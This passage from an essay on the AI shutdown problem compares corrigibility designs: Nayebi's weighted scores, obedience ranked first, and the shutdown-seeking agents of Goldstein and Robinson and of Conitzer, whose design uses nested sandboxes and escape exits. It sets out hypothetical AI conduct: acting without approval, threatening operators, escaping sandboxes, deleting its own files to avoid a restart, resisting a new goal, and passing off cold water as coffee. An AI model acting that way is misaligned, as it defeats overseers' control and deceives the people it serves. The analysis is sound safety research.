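Nayebi multiplies each score by a finite weight and adds the results. This sum can match a strict ranking only because the task score is limited. Suppose that limit, *B*, is 10 and the weights are 90, 60, 50, 45 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the robot's total by 2 × 90 = 180. If the switch is unaffected, the most the robot could gain on the other scores is 2 × 50 for truthfulness, 45 for low impact and 20 for the task, or 165 in total, so it waits. If *B* were 100, the gain from the task alone could reach 200, and the robot might act without asking unless the designer chose larger weights.

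Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a one-step game is always to wait for approval. In Russell's approach, a sufficiently confident robot acts without approval. In the file-deleting example, always waiting gave an average result of 1, while sometimes acting at once gave 1.75. But Nayebi's agent can send truthful messages. If it told the person which kind of code it had, always waiting would give 2.

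The second score penalises any change, so a robot loses points for breaking a working switch and also for repairing a broken one, which a corrigible agent should do.

A real agent would learn these scores imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the total error, where the constant depends on how far apart the weights are. In the example above, the constant is at least 0.13, and the proof multiplies errors in the learned scores by four. An error of 0.03 in the deference score, multiplied by its weight of 90, becomes 2.7. Multiplying that by four and by the constant puts the limit on the chance of a violation above 100%, so the theorem provides no guarantee, although the agent might still behave well.

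The version for agents that act over many steps has a more serious restriction. Let γ be the weight the agent gives the next step relative to the present one. The proof requires certain safety margins to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted scores' maximum sizes. One of those margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is always more than 4.5 times that weight, so the requirement can be met only if γ is below 0.1. The theorem therefore covers only agents that give the next step less than a tenth of the weight they give the present one. A more patient agent might act without permission once if this gave it many more steps in which to earn points for deference.

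Nayebi requires the agent to copy all five scores into any sub-agent it creates. An attacker could still change a copy afterwards. No test can determine for every altered agent whether it will ever misbehave, because someone could build an agent that misbehaves only if a certain computer program finishes, and no method can tell for every program whether it will. But checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

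### What absolute priority costs

If obedience always comes first, even a tiny improvement in it outweighs any amount of work. Suppose the coffee robot can deliver 100 coffees with a 99.9999% chance that its switch will work, or stand still all day testing the switch and raise that chance to 99.99995%. If it ranks the chance of obeying first, it will stand still. The coffee would affect its choice only when two options tied exactly on that chance, which would rarely happen because almost everything the robot does changes the chance slightly, including walking down a corridor where it might damage a wire.

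Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem in other rules. A robot whose first rule was never to kill anyone might refuse to drive out for coffee, since any drive could cause a fatal accident. They think a stop order is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and designers can work out its consequences in advance. That is reasonable when the order has arrived and the robot only has to obey it, but keeping the switch working for years is as uncertain as driving.

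A designer could treat all chances of a successful stop above, say, 99.99% as equally good, which would let the robot get on with its work. The limit would have to apply to the robot's whole working life, because a thousand decisions that each reduced the chance by 0.01% could bring it down to about 90%.

The robot also has to determine whether an order is genuine. The two-score ranking treats stopping without an order as being as bad as ignoring one, so the robot would choose whichever action was more likely to be correct, regardless of the consequences. A ventilator would switch itself off if it estimated a 51% chance that an order was genuine, even if obeying a false order would kill the patient, and a software agent would ignore an order with a 49% chance of being genuine, even if pausing would do no harm. If only ignoring a genuine order counted at the top level, the robot would stop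 for any message with the slightest chance of being real, so any prankster could stop it with a fake order.

Obeying a stop command at once is acceptable only if the robot has a safe state to stop in. Benavoli and colleagues compare this to switching off an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe because a qualified pilot can take over. Where there is no pilot, they say, designers must provide another safe state. Ranking shutdown above the task doesn't provide one, and it makes a badly designed stop more dangerous because the robot will carry it out whatever else is at stake.

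### Making shutdown the goal

The alternative is an agent that tries to get itself switched off. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already found a simple way to produce one in theory. They studied an ideal agent that knows exactly how its world works, and defined its death as the point after which it receives no more observations or rewards. Death then affects the agent's choices in the same way as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. They proved that the agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are all negative.

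A robot that earns a reward of 1 an hour for eight hours gets a total of 8 from staying on and 0 from being off. If its designer subtracts 2 from every hourly reward, staying on is worth −8, so being off is better. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but it does here because the reward for being off stays at 0.

Martin and colleagues suggested using a shutdown-seeking agent as a tripwire that would destroy itself when it became capable enough to be a threat. They warned that such an agent could also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to shut itself down is a hard design problem. They also proved that an ideal learning agent becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, whatever the real risk, because it never observes its own death. If a shutdown-seeking agent happened to survive several attempts with an effective method,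 it might therefore conclude that the method didn't work and look for another.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, turned the idea into a bargain:

1. Developers train an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, for example by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button.
2. They put the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open.
3. They offer to open the safe if the AI completes useful tasks.
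4. An AI that can't hack does the work. One that learns to hack opens the safe and switches itself off.

They propose similar arrangements for other dangerous abilities. If developers worry that an AI will gain internet access, they can put the instructions for shutting down on a website. If they worry that a robot will escape from a locked room, they can put the button outside the door.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for example as the AI's use of computing power falling below a certain level. A shutdown goal also leaves less room for the endless checking of Bostrom's paperclip maker, because an AI that has shut down can't keep checking. But training could still go wrong if an AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button came to care about the button itself, and disconnected it to keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that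 negative rewards like those in the 2016 theorem might tie the goal more closely to shutdown.

### Conitzer's safety valve

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) also makes shutdown the main goal, but the AI can have a second goal of being helpful if it fails to reach the first. The developers run the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. The shutdown button is between the two, so an AI that breaks out of the inner sandbox can press it without breaking out of the outer one.

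The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak. Any ability that would worry them should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox, and they tell it where these exits are. One exit might open when somebody visits a particular website, since an AI that can make people visit websites could probably get them to do other things. Another might open when the AI solves puzzles about what people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating them.

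As the AI becomes more capable, the intended result changes as follows.

| What the AI can do | What it should do |
|---|---|
| It can't leave the inner sandbox | Help people with their tasks |
| It can leave the inner sandbox but not the outer one | Press the button at once |
| It could also leave the outer sandbox | Press the button anyway, because it is the easiest way to shut down |

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

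- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
- That AI leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Conitzer calls them strong and presents them mainly as a list of what could go wrong. The first requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability, and the second fails if abilities jump from one system to the next. The website exit already looks out of date because developers now routinely give agents access to the internet. An agent with this goal would shut down almost immediately unless its developers chose a different exit.

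Conitzer also worries that the AI might spend its time trying to escape instead of working, but expects that designers can make it best for the AI to give up after a short attempt. This is difficult if shutdown has absolute priority, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping would then be worth more than all the work. Giving shutdown a finite value, such as 100 compared with 1 for each hour of work, would let the AI give up when its chances were poor. But if it expected more than 100 hours of work, it would rather stay on than press a button right in front of it. The bargain avoids this problem because the AI values the work only as a way to be switched off.

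### Threats, helpers and harmful routes

The oldest objection comes from Soares and colleagues, who feared that an agent that wanted to be off would manipulate people into switching it off. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules out such an agent because it requires that the agent not cause its shutdown button to be pressed, and his First Theorem gives reason to expect that this agent would try to. Threatening people is risky for most agents because the obvious response is to switch them off, but a shutdown-seeking agent would want that response.

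The bargain works only if no harmful route to shutdown is more likely to succeed than the harmless ones. These invented figures show each route's chance of success.

| Route | Early AI | AI that learns to hack | AI that learns to frighten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Open the safe | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Make people press the button | 20% | 20% | 97% |

The early AI works and the hacker shuts itself down, as its designers intended. The third AI threatens its operators.

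Goldstein and Robinson see this as a problem with how developers set up the AI's surroundings, and one that developers can correct. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, people can switch it off and change the next version so that this no longer works. They suggest answering bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI enough computing power to stay on but not enough to manipulate anyone. The AI would then have a better chance of being shut down quickly if it did its work.

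This is a fair answer when the harm is a few unpleasant pictures, but a weak one when the first threat could kill people, because the developers learn what to correct only after it has happened. A slow shutdown would have to remove the AI's ability to do harm as quickly as an ordinary emergency stop does. Otherwise, it would delay the stop when the operators most needed it.

The AI might also build other AIs as helpers, to speed up its work or to make sure that it stayed off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI building another AI faces the same dangers as a human developer, so it would want to build a safe one and might give it a shutdown goal too. Their reply holds while the first AI is running and needs the helper to behave. Once the first AI is off, nothing the helper does can matter to its goal, unless the helper might switch it back on.

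Conitzer raises the possibility that an AI whose goal is to shut down would help other AIs shut down before pressing its own button. Some theories of rational choice tell an agent to act as it hopes similar agents will act, and an AI following one of them might treat its own help as evidence that the others would help it. Conitzer suggests rewording the goal as shutting down without help from other AIs, but treats the example mainly as a warning that people would have to word such goals carefully.

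An AI with the goal of shutting down might also do so in a harmful way. If it had access to a bomb, it might destroy itself and kill many people. If it regarded its copies as part of itself, it might try to destroy every copy. Conitzer would make the goal "press the button and thereby shut down", so that neither an explosion nor a press that left the AI running would count as success. He would also tell the AI to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world. These instructions help, but they require a definition of a small effect, a problem the shutdown goal was supposed to make less urgent.

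### After the AI switches itself off

Goldstein and Robinson count the chance to try again after an AI shuts itself down as one of the method's main benefits, because the failure leaves developers with a machine that is off and information about what it could do. Conitzer's proof, however, requires developers to stop building stronger AI at that point. If they make the safe harder to open and start again, each new version will be able to do more before it reaches the button. Conitzer accepts that this would make the safeguard pointless, and notes that any method that relies on switching off a worrying AI has the same weakness.

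According to Goldstein and Robinson, an AI that wants to be off only for a while may protect itself against people who would disable it permanently. They think one that wants to be off for good has less reason to do this. But if it expects its developers to restart it, it has a reason to stop them, for example by destroying its own files. It may also resist being given a different goal, because it would then be less likely to shut down.

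Even a harmless shutdown can come at a bad time. Conitzer imagines people depending for years on an AI that keeps failing to leave the inner sandbox, until one day it finds a way out. Restoring an older version might not help if the way out came from a widely publicised discovery, since the older version could use that discovery too. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that an AI either finds immediately or never finds.

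Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, then giving the finished systems ordinary goals. Customers would get an AI that doesn't try to make them switch it off, but they would lose the tripwire, and the finished AI would have the same reason to avoid shutdown as the coffee robot.

### What happens to the work

The two approaches treat the task very differently when nobody has ordered a stop.

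| Design | What the agent does | What can take it away from its work |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience ranked first | The task, if its options make a stop equally reliable | Any way to make a stop slightly more reliable |
| Nayebi's five scores | The task, with approval for each action | Slow answers from people, or a task that needs large changes to the world |
| Goldstein and Robinson's bargain | The task, if that is the likeliest way to get switched off | An easier way to get switched off |
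| Conitzer's two goals | Attempts to escape, then the task | A new chance of escape |

The first two agents still value the work itself. A coffee robot that ranks obedience first prefers to deliver hot coffee rather than cold, unless someone has told it to stop. A robot whose goal is its own shutdown has reason to make good coffee only if the owner checks it before pressing the button. If the owner doesn't taste it first, a covered cup of cold water is enough to get the robot switched off before anyone complains.
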